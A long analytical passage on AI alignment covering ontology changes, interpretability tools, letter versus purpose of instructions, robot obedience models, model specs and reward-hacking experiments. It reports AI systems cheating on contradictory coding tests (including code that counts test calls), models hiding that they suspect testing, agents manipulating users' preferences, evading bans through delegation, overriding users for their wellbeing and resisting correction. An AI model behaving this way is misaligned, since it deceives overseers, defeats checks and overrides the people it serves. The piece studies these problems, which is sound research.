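Demski adapts Wentworth's ghost example to this problem. Suppose you and nearly everyone you know try to please your ancestors' ghosts, and this is how you explain why lying and murder are wrong. If you already know how you would change your mind on learning that there are no ghosts, an AI that understands you well can use that knowledge. The problem is hard when you don't trust your own reaction. You might keep your values and drop the explanations. You might drop every value you had explained by ghosts and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have come to hold anyway.

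An agent could try to predict what you would decide with more knowledge and more time to think. Soares warns that a powerful search for arguments that would settle your mind might find ones that cause a religious conversion or a psychotic breakdown. Restricting the search to valid arguments requires a way to recognise them. Asking you isn't enough, because you would also approve of an invalid argument if it were persuasive enough.

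### Finding the programmer

An agent that doesn't know how to translate its goal into a new ontology can ask the programmer only if it can still identify the programmer, and "the programmer" is also a concept from its old model. An agent whose model described programmers as creatures made of carbon atoms might look through a world of quantum fields and find none. The discovery that made its goal unclear would then also prevent it from asking for a correction. Adding a rule for finding the programmer creates another rule that the agent may have to translate.

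This difficulty can also arise from how a system models its operator. Soares describes a system that labels part of its model the "model of the operator" and reads the operator's preferences from that part. At first, that part may be little more than a reward function. Later, the system might represent the operator as a changing collection of cells, which consist of atoms, which arise from quantum fields. Its rules for extracting preferences have to keep working as the model changes, even though a collection of cells has no component labelled "what this person wants".

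The designer could define the programmer as the cause of the messages from a certain keyboard. That definition doesn't depend on a particular theory of physics, but it would make anyone who took over the keyboard the programmer. It also doesn't specify which cause the agent should look for, since the keys, the programmer's fingers, the programmer's brain and the teacher who taught the programmer to type all helped cause the messages.

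A more promising approach would identify the programmer at a high level and let the lower-level details change. Engineers think about wings when they design an aeroplane, and about atoms only when they need chemistry. An agent whose model also had several levels of description could replace its account of atoms and still represent the programmer. Soares suggests that an agent that finds a better model of all its past observations could use it to reinterpret the old examples and attach their labels to the right things again. The agent would then work out which part of the new model corresponds to the programmer. He thinks stating this precisely will require new ideas. It would also leave some questions open, such as which of two copies of the programmer the agent should obey.

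### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

All these problems would be smaller if capable minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth gives the example of a tree. You can learn something about other trees by examining one, so an alien or an AI that wanted to make good predictions would probably notice the pattern, however strange the rest of its model was. Alignment researchers call such concepts natural abstractions.

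Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents is the most precise version of this idea, and it shows where the hope of translation is weakest. If depression is a set of problems that reinforce one another, it meets neither of the theorem's conditions for guaranteeing that a concept translates. Poor sleep directly causes tiredness, so the two remain related even when you know how depressed someone is, and neither symptom alone reveals the level of depression. Such a concept might still translate, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Agreement on concepts also wouldn't settle every question of value. Two minds could share the concepts "chimpanzee", "empathy" and "language" and still not know whether chimpanzees count as persons.

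Recent work on neural networks gives some reason for optimism. Researchers had long thought that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread this evidence. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements in architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, a network could pick up human concepts from photographs that people chose or text that people wrote, whether or not other minds would form those concepts independently.

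Researchers can also see patterns that aren't there. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a brain-scanning study that appeared to find responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. They report that several popular methods for interpreting AI models produce plausible explanations even of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. A readable description of a network's concepts is therefore weak evidence until researchers have tested it against alternatives.

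*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with a built-in partial test. One language model describes the internal activity of another in writing, and a third tries to reconstruct the original activity from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. This is encouraging for the problem of the two reporters, because descriptions aren't rewarded for matching what a person would believe. But they aren't directly rewarded for being true either, and the models could in principle pass information through odd choices of wording, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

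Other tools look for single concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a lens that reads out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The earlier version averaged over many positions in a text, including some that added mostly noise. The new one groups similar internal states and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they call the result preliminary.

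Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how its models work. That has proved difficult, and the team now favours research that could improve safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, reported a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier. Translating internal activity into text has gone better, and Anthropic uses such tools in monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The need for them is growing because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

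A programmer could already use such tools to look for signs that an AI's concept of "comfortable" differs from their own, at least in familiar situations. People and AIs may use the same word for different concepts. Someone who asks for a fusion power generator probably has a safe one in mind, while an AI might use the phrase for anything that produces fusion power efficiently. New concepts would be harder to check. If an AI's physics included something no human had thought of, a tool that describes everything in English could at best explain it in terms of things people already know, and a programmer reading the description would be like the medieval physician reading about bacteria.

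## Arguments for following the letter and for following the purpose

Even an agent that shared all of its programmer's concepts would have to decide how far to consider the reasons for an instruction. The programmer who wrote "21 °C" had a reason, and a further reason for that one, and the agent could act on any of them. Knowing more about the programmer's mind doesn't settle which to act on, because the question is how much an agent should decide for other people.

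### Four goals for one office

The programmer chose 21 °C to keep people comfortable, and presumably wanted them comfortable because comfort is good for them. After a month of thought, the programmer might want the heating to do something quite different. Suppose one employee is still at her desk at eight o'clock on a January evening, with a deadline the next morning. She has been sitting still for hours and feels slightly cold.

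| Goal the agent acts on | What it does | What it needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 21 °C | Leaves the heating alone | The temperature |
| Keep people comfortable | Warms the room to 23 °C | How she feels |
| Serve their wellbeing | Lets the room cool so that she goes home to sleep | What is good for her |
| Do what the programmer would want on reflection | Perhaps stops heating the office after six, to reduce emissions | How the programmer's opinions would change |

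Acting on comfort makes the room warmer while acting on wellbeing makes it colder, so a higher goal can require the opposite of a lower one. An agent that stops at 21 °C repeats its mistake with the movers, since it keeps to the number even when that no longer serves the programmer's purpose. An agent that acts on wellbeing leaves a woman with a deadline in a cold room because it has concluded that she works too much. It may be right about her health, but the programmer asked for heating, and the agent has acted on its own view of how she should live instead.

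The highest goal can also favor following the lowest one, because after a month of thought the programmer might decide that heating systems should hold a temperature and not try to change when people go to bed.

An agent can use a purpose to interpret an instruction without adopting the purpose as a goal of its own. In an earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI (2025) told models to consider a user's plausible unstated goals when interpreting instructions, but never to pursue goals that the instructions don't state or logically require. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for example, the model can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. A heating agent that followed this rule could use comfort to choose between two readings of "mean atomic motion", and to turn the radiators down for the movers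 if its instructions left it any latitude. But it could not pursue comfort in ways its instructions don't cover, such as ordering softer chairs.

### Why a programmer might want literal obedience

Literal criteria make an agent easier to predict. Anyone who knows the target temperature can say what the heating will do tonight, but predicting an agent that aims for comfort requires knowing what it believes about the people in the room. OpenAI gave a similar reason for including default rules in its Model Spec. A model could in theory derive many of them from broader principles, but doing so in each conversation would be impractical and make its behaviour less predictable.

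The best reply to the argument that literal agents are predictable is that a programmer can predict that such an agent will obey the words without being able to predict the results. The designers of the Lego-stacking robot knew exactly what they had rewarded but did not expect the robot to flip the block over. People can often predict one another better from purposes than from literal instructions. If you ask a colleague to keep the office warm, you can be confident that they won't seal the vents, even though you never mentioned vents.

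Literal criteria are also easier to check. A building manager can compare a temperature log with the 21 °C target in a minute. If the log shows 17 °C and the agent explains that people preferred it, the manager has to find out who was there and how they felt. However, a criterion that is easy to check may also be easy to satisfy in the wrong way, as with the agent that had its thermometer in a box. A programmer can get some of both advantages by letting the agent act on comfort but making it report every departure from 21 °C, so that people know when to look more closely.

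A more serious worry is that an agent allowed to appeal to purposes can usually find one that permits what it was already inclined to do. A heating agent penalized for using energy might conclude that the programmer really wanted people to get used to the cold. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that models have to follow the spirit of their rules for the system to work well, but expects this to have bad consequences once they are capable enough and under enough logical pressure. He compares this to Isaac Asimov's fiction, in which robots that must not harm human beings conclude that they must protect humanity as a whole, and end up secretly steering its history. He doubts that telling models to do what people mean avoids the problem, though he says it helps that language models are good at this.

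But self-serving agents can exploit the letter of an instruction too. Suppose a user tells a model not to send an email, and the model asks another agent to send it. The model has obeyed the words, and we can see what is wrong only by considering the purpose of the ban. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the current spec has a new note against getting around restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

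These two risks suggest that an agent should be allowed to use purposes to add restrictions but not to remove them. The heating agent could then conclude that it mustn't seal the vents, although nobody had forbidden it, but not that it may open a window it had been told to keep shut. This rule does little harm if somebody is there to change the instruction. If the room fills with smoke and nobody answers, however, the agent will wrongly keep the window shut, so a programmer who adopts the rule should also write exceptions for emergencies.

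The last argument for following the letter is that it leaves decisions with the programmer. People have reasons they don't mention, and they are entitled to make choices that an AI would consider unwise. An example in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) shows the limits of this argument. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but his helper knows it is in box B. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision to take box A from his "volition", which is for box B.

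The helper could hand over box A, hand over box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond. Handing over box A follows Fred's words but hardly respects his choice, because he asked for it to get the diamond, which is in box B. The helper could also open both boxes or advise Fred to ask for box B. Fred then gets what he wants and still makes the decision himself. The argument from the programmer's authority therefore supports telling people what they don't know at least as strongly as it supports obeying them literally.

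### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main argument for following the purpose is that no programmer can foresee every case. Soares imagines telling a very capable system to find a process that removes cancerous cells from a human body without harming that human. This wording doesn't rule out stealing resources, filling the countryside with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments. The programmers could forbid each of these as they thought of it, but the system would keep searching, including among methods they hadn't thought of.

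Defenders of the letter can reply that an agent doesn't have to guess in an unforeseen case, because the programmer can add a general instruction to stop and ask whenever the words don't clearly apply. This is a good policy for many tasks, although asking has drawbacks. It doesn't help with kidnapping, because the words clearly apply there and permit it. Stopping isn't always safe either. If a heating agent switches itself off in January to wait for an answer, the pipes may freeze.

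The case for following the letter is weaker still after an ontology change, because the goal's wording may no longer have a definite meaning. When "mean kinetic energy of the atoms" could refer to two quantities, nobody can check the log against the formula or predict the agent's behaviour until somebody has chosen one of them. A supporter of the letter could answer that a mechanical method such as de Blanc's preserves much of the value of following the letter, because engineers could agree on the matching procedure in advance, inspect its result and be sure that the agent had not added its own theory of what people want.

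That is a real advantage over inferring a purpose. The procedure protects against an agent that invents convenient purposes, but it doesn't keep the decision with the programmer, because the result still isn't something the programmer wrote. In the five-place corridor, neither programmer chose place five, and neither could have predicted it without knowing that the corridor was longer and how the matching works.

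### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have a similar dispute about statutes. In 1958 the *Harvard Law Review* published an exchange between two legal philosophers, H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, who discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. Hart said the rule plainly forbids cars, but asked whether it also forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He argued that a general word must have a core of settled cases, or nobody could use it to communicate a rule, but that it also has a "penumbra" of doubtful ones. A judge can't deduce whether roller skates are vehicles, so in such cases the judge has to consider what the rule is for.

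Fuller replied with the example of a truck from the Second World War that some patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is in perfect working order, so it looks like a core case of a vehicle, yet it isn't obvious that the rule forbids the memorial. Fuller concluded that even easy cases are easy only because we already know roughly what the rule is meant to achieve.

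He also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. The police arrest two people under it. One is a passenger who nodded off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. The other is a man who had settled down on a bench with a blanket and pillow but was still awake. Only the passenger was asleep, but the man with the pillow seems to be the person the rule was meant to keep out.

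Frederick Schauer, a later legal philosopher, defended Hart by pointing out that the truck is a vehicle whatever we think of the memorial. The example troubles us only because the words have a meaning of their own that conflicts with the purpose. Whether judges should let the purpose override the words is then a choice about how much power to give them. This seems the better account of how words work, but it doesn't show that judges should enforce the words against the memorial.

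The office example contains both kinds of case. The formula gives a definite but unwelcome result for the movers, as the park rule does for the truck. Zero-point motion is more like roller skates, because the words leave the question open, so the agent has to use the purpose there, even on Hart's view. An ontology change can also remove the core, which hardly ever happens to a park rule. If an agent finds no atoms in its new model, it has no clear cases from which to reason about doubtful ones.

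Hart also argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that lawmakers' aims are incomplete because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and this applies closely to programmers. People who banned vehicles to keep a park quiet never decided how much quiet to give up for children with electric toy cars. When the toy cars arrive, someone has to weigh the quiet against the children's play, which makes the aim more definite. A judge who looks for the lawmakers' purpose in such a case may find that they hadn't formed one.

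The analogy with statutes also fails in other ways, which don't all favour the same side. A statute applies to millions of people who need to plan around its words, and the legislators who passed it may have wanted different things. A programmer is often one person who can explain the purpose of an instruction and rewrite it the same day. The purpose is therefore easier to find than in law, and other people have less reason to rely on the wording.

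On the other hand, a court, not the driver, decides what counts as a vehicle. Both sides argue in public, and the loser can appeal. An AI agent acts on its own interpretation of its instruction, perhaps thousands of times a day and before anyone can object. Judges can also assume that the lawmakers shared their language and way of life. The freedom that Fuller would give a judge is therefore more dangerous in an agent, unless someone can review how the agent uses it.

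### When a robot should disobey

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models part of the dispute mathematically. A human gives an order at each step, and a robot decides whether to carry it out. The two share a reward, which is a weighted sum of features, as in inverse reward design. Only the human knows the weights, $\theta$, but here the robot infers them from the orders.

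The human makes mistakes. The probability of an order $o$ is

$$P(o \mid \theta) \propto \exp\!\big(Q(o;\theta)/\beta\big)$$

where $Q(o;\theta)$ is the value of carrying it out. Here $\beta$ measures how erratic the human is, so a high value means the opposite of what it meant in inverse reward design. Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot with one that infers the weights and then does what seems best. The inferring robot's "autonomy advantage" is the extra reward it expects compared with obeying:

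$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{robot's action}) - R(\text{order})\big]$$

If the robot's model of the human is right and it uses the orders optimally, $\Delta$, its expected advantage over always obeying, is never negative. The robot can always obey, so it departs from an order only when it expects to do better. An optimal robot always obeys if and only if the human always gives the best order. When the human is more erratic, the robot eventually gains more by disobeying but takes longer to learn.

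A small example shows how this works. Suppose that each morning the programmer orders the heating agent to make the office warm or cool, and gets it right 90% of the time. The agent starts out undecided and assumes that the same setting is right every day. After nine orders for "warm", the programmer orders "cool". The odds that "warm" is right are now

$$9^{9} \times \tfrac{1}{9} = 9^{8} \approx 43 \text{ million to } 1$$

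so the agent treats the tenth order as a slip and warms the office. If its assumptions are right, it will soon have the correct setting almost every day, while an obedient agent will have it nine days in ten.

Suppose the programmer ordered "cool" because the movers were coming. The agent's model has no feature for movers, so it does the same calculation and is just as confident, but the movers overheat. An agent whose model did include movers would have no earlier moving days to learn from, so it would start from even odds, take the order as good evidence and obey.

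Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. They usually gave the robot ten possible actions with ten random features each, then removed features from its model or added irrelevant ones. A robot with missing features obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than blind obedience. A robot with extra features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but still ended up with the full advantage over blind obedience. They conclude that designers who are unsure what people care about should give the robot too many features rather than too few.

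They also give the robot a way to detect that features are missing. The robot always obeys its first orders (ten in the experiment) and checks whether any weights in its model would make each order the best choice. If there are often no such weights, it keeps obeying. This robot did better than the ordinary one when features were missing and equally well when none were.

The test would work on a heating agent that can choose among 12, 21 and 30 °C and believes that reward is some weight times the temperature. A positive weight makes 30 °C best and a negative weight makes 12 °C best. No weight makes 21 °C the best of the three, so an order for 21 °C shows that something is wrong. The test would not have helped the movers, because a suitable weight can explain either "warm" or "cool" on its own.

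This is a good argument against disobeying on the basis of a simple model. It is less clear how well it applies to real people, since the human in the analysis is a formula that makes random errors, and Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people aren't like this. Their analysis also assumes that the robot always knows what would count as obeying, but after an ontology change, even a robot that wanted to obey blindly might not know. They advise aiming for robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but making sure for now that robots err on the side of obedience.

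### "Do what I mean"

Milli and colleagues trace the phrase "do what I mean" to software that the computer scientist Warren Teitelman described in 1970, which corrected programmers' errors by working out what they had intended to write. Soares uses the phrase for a much more ambitious design, a system that reads its operator's preferences from a labelled part of its own model and then rates possible outcomes by those preferences.

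Following the purpose is attractive because nobody has to write down everything that matters or assemble a training set that covers it. The cancer system would know not to kidnap anyone from its ordinary knowledge of people. In 2015 Soares thought it hard to make immediate progress on designing such a system, but language models have since learned to guess much of what people mean without being designed that way.

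Soares also describes a hazard in the design itself. If the system rates actions by the operator's preferences and can influence the operator, it may rate highly any action that makes those preferences easier to satisfy. The heating agent could reduce its work by persuading the staff to like 17 °C. The designer can't simply forbid the agent to influence people, because every question it asks influences them a little.

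The designer could tie the goal to what people wanted before the agent acted. This would remove the agent's reason to manipulate them, but the agent would also ignore preferences that people later changed for good reasons. For example, a programmer might read about energy prices and decide that 19 °C is enough. The agent needs a standard for telling honest persuasion from manipulation, and the operator's preferences don't provide one if the agent can change them.

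Soares thinks "do what I mean" may be enough for concrete goals, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, but may not be enough when the operators don't know what they mean. For example, someone who asks for "what I would want if I had more time to think" hasn't yet worked out what that is.

### What the programmer would want on reflection

Yudkowsky suggested measuring how far an agent's extrapolation has moved from a person's actual decision. The distance is short if the person would readily agree with the extrapolation once someone explained it, as Fred would about box B. It is medium if the person would need extended education and argument to see it, and long if they would find it incomprehensible. In the office, warming the room to 23 °C is a short distance from what the employee wants. Sending her home to bed is further away, and she might agree the next morning.

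Two other quantities limit what the agent can infer. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolation is, and "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself. For example, a person's wishes are muddled if they would refuse a banana when given one but complain if they didn't get one.

Yudkowsky argues that human helpers should not extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people predict badly and are too fond of running one another's lives. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept the friend's decision. By this rule, the agent may suggest that the employee go home, but it can't turn the radiators off to make her leave.

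Yudkowsky doesn't think the same rule works for every machine. In one example, a genie explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, but Fred doesn't understand the danger and orders it to stop arguing, so the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. A more powerful agent can do more harm by deferring to someone who doesn't understand the request, but it also does more harm when it is mistaken about what people really want, so greater power strengthens the arguments on both sides.

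Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should act on humankind's "coherent extrapolated volition". This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together, as far as their wishes agree. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%.

Under this proposal, the programmer is one person among billions. That would be absurd for a request about the heating, but Yudkowsky was asking what an AI should do if it could shape everyone's future, not how it should interpret a programmer's request. Soares argues that a system that served only its operators could then give a tiny group control of humanity's future, which is a reason not to settle for the programmer's own wishes. Going to the top of the chain may therefore be the wrong way to follow an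 instruction and still be a reasonable way to decide who should instruct an AI that powerful.

The proposal also has a safeguard that more modest agents could use. Distance and spread should weaken "do this" much faster than they weaken "don't do that". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky doesn't think this would be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would be a reason to stop people destroying existing cheesecakes. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. A heating agent could likewise treat a doubtful prediction about the programmer's future views as a reason to delay scrapping the boiler, but not as a reason to scrap it.

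### How OpenAI and Anthropic tell models to read instructions

Companies that build language models have to choose a place on this chain, whether or not their models follow the choice. OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that "faithfulness to human intent" is now the foundation of OpenAI's approach. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where their instructions don't address the situation.

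In the passages of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI objects to models that follow instructions only literally, because they fail in cases people did not fully anticipate. It objects equally to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the person's judgement with its own. A model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again. For example, it can point out that the user may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

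Under this policy, the model can invite people to reflect but can't do it for them. Fred's helper could tell him about box B and then give him whichever box he asks for. In the office, the agent could mention to the employee that it was late, and would then warm the room.

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a model given an unclear instruction was supposed to give an answer that works under several readings, or to make a safe guess, state its assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It was to assume that users have goals much like those of an average, reasonable person. This assumption suits most users but fails those with unusual needs, unless the conversation mentions them. The new version has a section on using conversations, memories and other context to infer what people want. Mowshowitz summarises it as saying that the model should use such evidence without overgeneralising from it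 or overriding the details of the request.

The rules are stricter when instructions conflict or when a model acts in the world. According to OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, a model should prioritize both the letter and the spirit of instructions from whoever has more authority, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users. The 2025 version also required agents to stay within an agreed scope, even if stepping outside it seemed to be in the user's best interest.

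In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Claude must balance these against respect for people's right to make decisions within their own purview and care for their long-term wellbeing. Claude should generally follow a business's unusual instruction as long as there is plausibly a legitimate reason for it, even an unstated one. If Claude declines a task, it may suggest another way to reach the goal, but it should not do something other than what the person requested unless they ask.

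The two policies would probably lead to the same action on the evening in January. Both allow the agent to interpret the number in light of the employee's comfort, and neither allows it to leave her cold for her own good. They differ more in what they rely on. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action, whereas Anthropic emphasises character and virtue, and he thinks the October update widened the gap. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable, easier to check and harder to manipulate, and it keeps a few absolute ones for the gravest harms. It prefers judgement for everything else because it expects judgement to adapt better to new situations and worries that training on rigid rules could generalise badly.

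The same difference appears in how the companies want models to interpret the companies' own documents. OpenAI wants a model that thinks a rule has an unintended result to raise the matter instead of acting on a better rule that it expects OpenAI to adopt. Anthropic asks Claude to use whichever interpretation makes the constitution the most coherent version of itself, judged by the text, the company's explanations and Claude's understanding of its broader intentions. This gives Claude guidance when the document's wording no longer fits the circumstances. It also makes it easier for Claude to misjudge what Anthropic meant, and checking for coherence alone won't reveal the mistake, since a document can have more than one coherent reading.

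## Understanding an intention and acting on it

Rules for interpreting instructions, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, help only if a model acts on the interpretation it reaches. A system can know what its programmer meant and still do something else, just as people use contraception even though they know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction. For years this dispute was theoretical because the machines didn't exist, but researchers can now run experiments on language models. Even so, an agent that ignores its user's intention often looks the same as one that has misunderstood it.

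### A genie that knows what you meant

Suppose you ask a genie to fulfil your values, and the result is a disaster. The genie may have been too stupid to understand the wish, too weak to grant it, or hostile to you, or it may have understood exactly what you meant and not cared. The first three explanations don't fit a superintelligent machine that nobody built to hate people, but that doesn't mean such a machine would grant wishes well, because the fourth could still apply.

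This argument relies on a distinction between what a system knows and what it uses to choose its actions. In the office, let $U_1$ be the programmer's formula for 21 °C, and let $U_2$ be the comfort of the people in the room. An agent whose goal is $U_1$ chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb{E}[U_1 \mid a]$$

This expression does not include the probability that the programmer meant $U_2$, so learning about the programmer's intention can change the agent's behaviour only indirectly, for example by leading it to expect that someone may switch it off.

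Suppose that while the movers are working, holding the temperature scores 1 under the formula and 0 for comfort, and cooling the room scores 0 under the formula and 1 for comfort. The agent is 99.9% sure that the programmer meant comfort, but it holds the temperature anyway. An agent of the kind Dewey described, with the same knowledge of the programmer, weights each possible goal by its probability. It values holding at 0.001 and cooling at 0.999, so it cools the room.

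A programmer who wants a system to do what they mean has to put that instruction into code at the start, when the system isn't yet clever enough to interpret it and the programmer can't state it precisely. The code will therefore contain a rough criterion for "what I mean", and the system will pursue that criterion. Waiting for the system to become cleverer won't solve this, because it will then see the flaw but have no reason to fix it. A system may also become good at improving its own software long before it becomes a good judge of human values, because these are different skills.

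Such a system might also resist correction, as Yudkowsky warned in 2001. Soares suggests it might remove the part of itself that learns from new examples. Understanding its programmers better would only help it anticipate the correction.

The genie argument shows that a system could understand an intention without following it. It doesn't establish how likely this is, and it depends on the assumption that the goal is separate from everything else the system knows.

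### Would such a machine be incoherent?

Loosemore argues in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* that a machine like the genie would contradict itself. In one scenario he criticises, an AI with the goal of maximising human pleasure plans to put everybody on a dopamine drip against their will. A superintelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, its probabilities contain errors and it has to cut some searches short. It would also have overwhelming evidence that this plan came from a design error, because its designers would be telling it so.

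To go ahead, the machine would have to treat its own conclusions as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". It would do this despite knowing that it was fallible. Loosemore adds that a machine that ignored such evidence about the drip would probably have ignored evidence on other occasions too, so it would never have become superintelligent.

Loosemore also suggests "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that an AI could satisfy such a check by rewiring the programmers' brains. Loosemore asks why it would rewire them before checking whether they approved. In his view, the scenario works only if its author has decided that efficiency matters more to the AI than the check, and a designer could easily give efficiency a lower priority.

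One reader of the essay replied by imagining programmers who try to write down benevolence and produce a rule, B001, that doesn't quite match it. The AI may realise that they would have preferred a different rule, B002, but nothing in B001 requires it to switch. Loosemore answered that he had meant "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and that his essay was about the gap between that sense and the one in the code. Another reader then accused him of using the word in both senses. This reader argued that if it means whatever the code defines, an AI that forces people onto the drip has no inconsistent beliefs, and if it means real benevolence, Loosemore has given no reason to think that the AI has any opinion about it. Loosemore called the comment rude and incoherent and declined to discuss it.

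The readers' answers refute the charge of incoherence. Knowing that you are fallible is a reason to doubt your beliefs, but a goal such as B001 isn't a belief. An AI can accept that its programmers wanted something else and made a mistake when they wrote B001, without believing anything false or contradictory. A third reader wondered whether a drive to seek the truth would make an AI care about actual benevolence. Such a drive would only give the AI a reason to find out what benevolence is, and the genie already knows that.

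The checking code is a better reply. If the check covers every plan, including plans to alter the programmers, it rejects rewiring their brains. But then somebody has designed the system to reject plans that conflict with the programmers' intentions, and the genie argument is only that this won't happen by itself. Loosemore seems to accept this, since he compares building an AI without trying to give it empathy to building a bridge without trying to make it hold a person's weight. The remaining disagreement is about difficulty, since he calls designing an AI to have empathy an "elementary step", while his opponents think a small error in that step could be disastrous.

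The two sides also make different assumptions about where a system stores its goal. In the genie argument, the goal is a fixed function in a separate component, and the rest of the system serves it. Loosemore expects successful AI to work more like a human mind, through what he calls "swarm relaxation", in which many small elements adjust to one another to satisfy a large number of weak constraints. The same process produces both thoughts and motives. No single faulty line could then send the whole system off course, because the rest of the system's knowledge would counteract the error.

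Language models fit neither description exactly, but they are closer to Loosemore's. The same trained parameters hold their knowledge and produce their behaviour, and nobody can identify a utility function among them. If Loosemore is right about such systems, they should tend to abandon a plan once they infer that the programmer wouldn't want it.

### Did specifying values turn out to be easy?

In 2023, the abilities of language models led to an argument about what earlier writers had predicted. Many of those writers, including Soares and Yudkowsky, worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A critic claimed that MIRI had expected it to be hard to specify human values, that is, to give a computer an explicit function that matches ordinary people's judgements of outcomes fairly accurately. The critic argued that language models had made this look easier than MIRI expected.

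The critic didn't claim that MIRI had predicted AI would fail to understand human values. An AI that understands them might still lie about them or stay silent, whereas an explicit function returns a value for any outcome someone gives it.

A defender of MIRI replied that the institute had never considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem, and didn't expect it to solve much of the problem. The critic then quoted an Arbital article about a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. According to the article, having this function "probably solves the whole problem".

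The critic acknowledged that one function has to be as good as an ordinary person, while the other has to capture human values completely. This difference matters a great deal after a change of ontology. Given an English description of the movers, a language model can output that they shouldn't overheat. Arbital's function would have to find the movers in a description of quantum fields, and then judge outcomes that no person has ever considered. The models' success is good evidence that guessing ordinary motivations has become much easier, but it is weak evidence about the harder function.

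Neither side claimed that a system with good judgement about values would necessarily act on it. A programmer with the critic's function would still have to make a system act on the function's output.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Researchers can study this experimentally with coding agents. A user describes a program in words and supplies automated tests, which run the program and compare its output with the expected results. The tests are literal criteria, and an agent can sometimes pass them without writing the program the user described. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating.

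According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of runs on its general set of tasks and in over 30% of runs on research engineering tasks. OpenAI's o3 told METR that its plan to cheat didn't match the user's intention, so it could work out what the user wanted. But it may have considered the user's wishes only when METR asked about them.

Researchers can state the intention and see whether the agent still cheats. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two sets of coding tasks so that they contradicted the written description. In some tasks they changed one expected result. For example, a test might require a function that checks for prime numbers to return false for 7. In others they added a second test that required a different output for the same input. No program can pass these tests and also follow the description.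 The researchers instructed agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty test.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of tasks from large software projects with one changed result, and on 54% with contradictory tests. It cheated on only 2.9% of shorter programming puzzles with one changed result.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect on how often models cheated on the puzzles. With contradictory tests and looser instructions, GPT-5 cheated in as many as 92% of tasks. The strict instructions lowered this to 1%, and lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the large projects, the same kind of change lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

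GPT-5 nearly stopped cheating on the puzzles once the instructions covered the case, as we would expect if it had misunderstood what was wanted. Misunderstanding is a much weaker explanation for the 54% cheating rate on the large projects, because the instructions covered those cases too and an agent can hardly pass contradictory tests by accident. Some agents wrote programs that counted how often a test had called them, so that they could return a different answer to the same question the second time. An agent has to notice the conflict to write such code, so these runs are among the best evidence of indifference.

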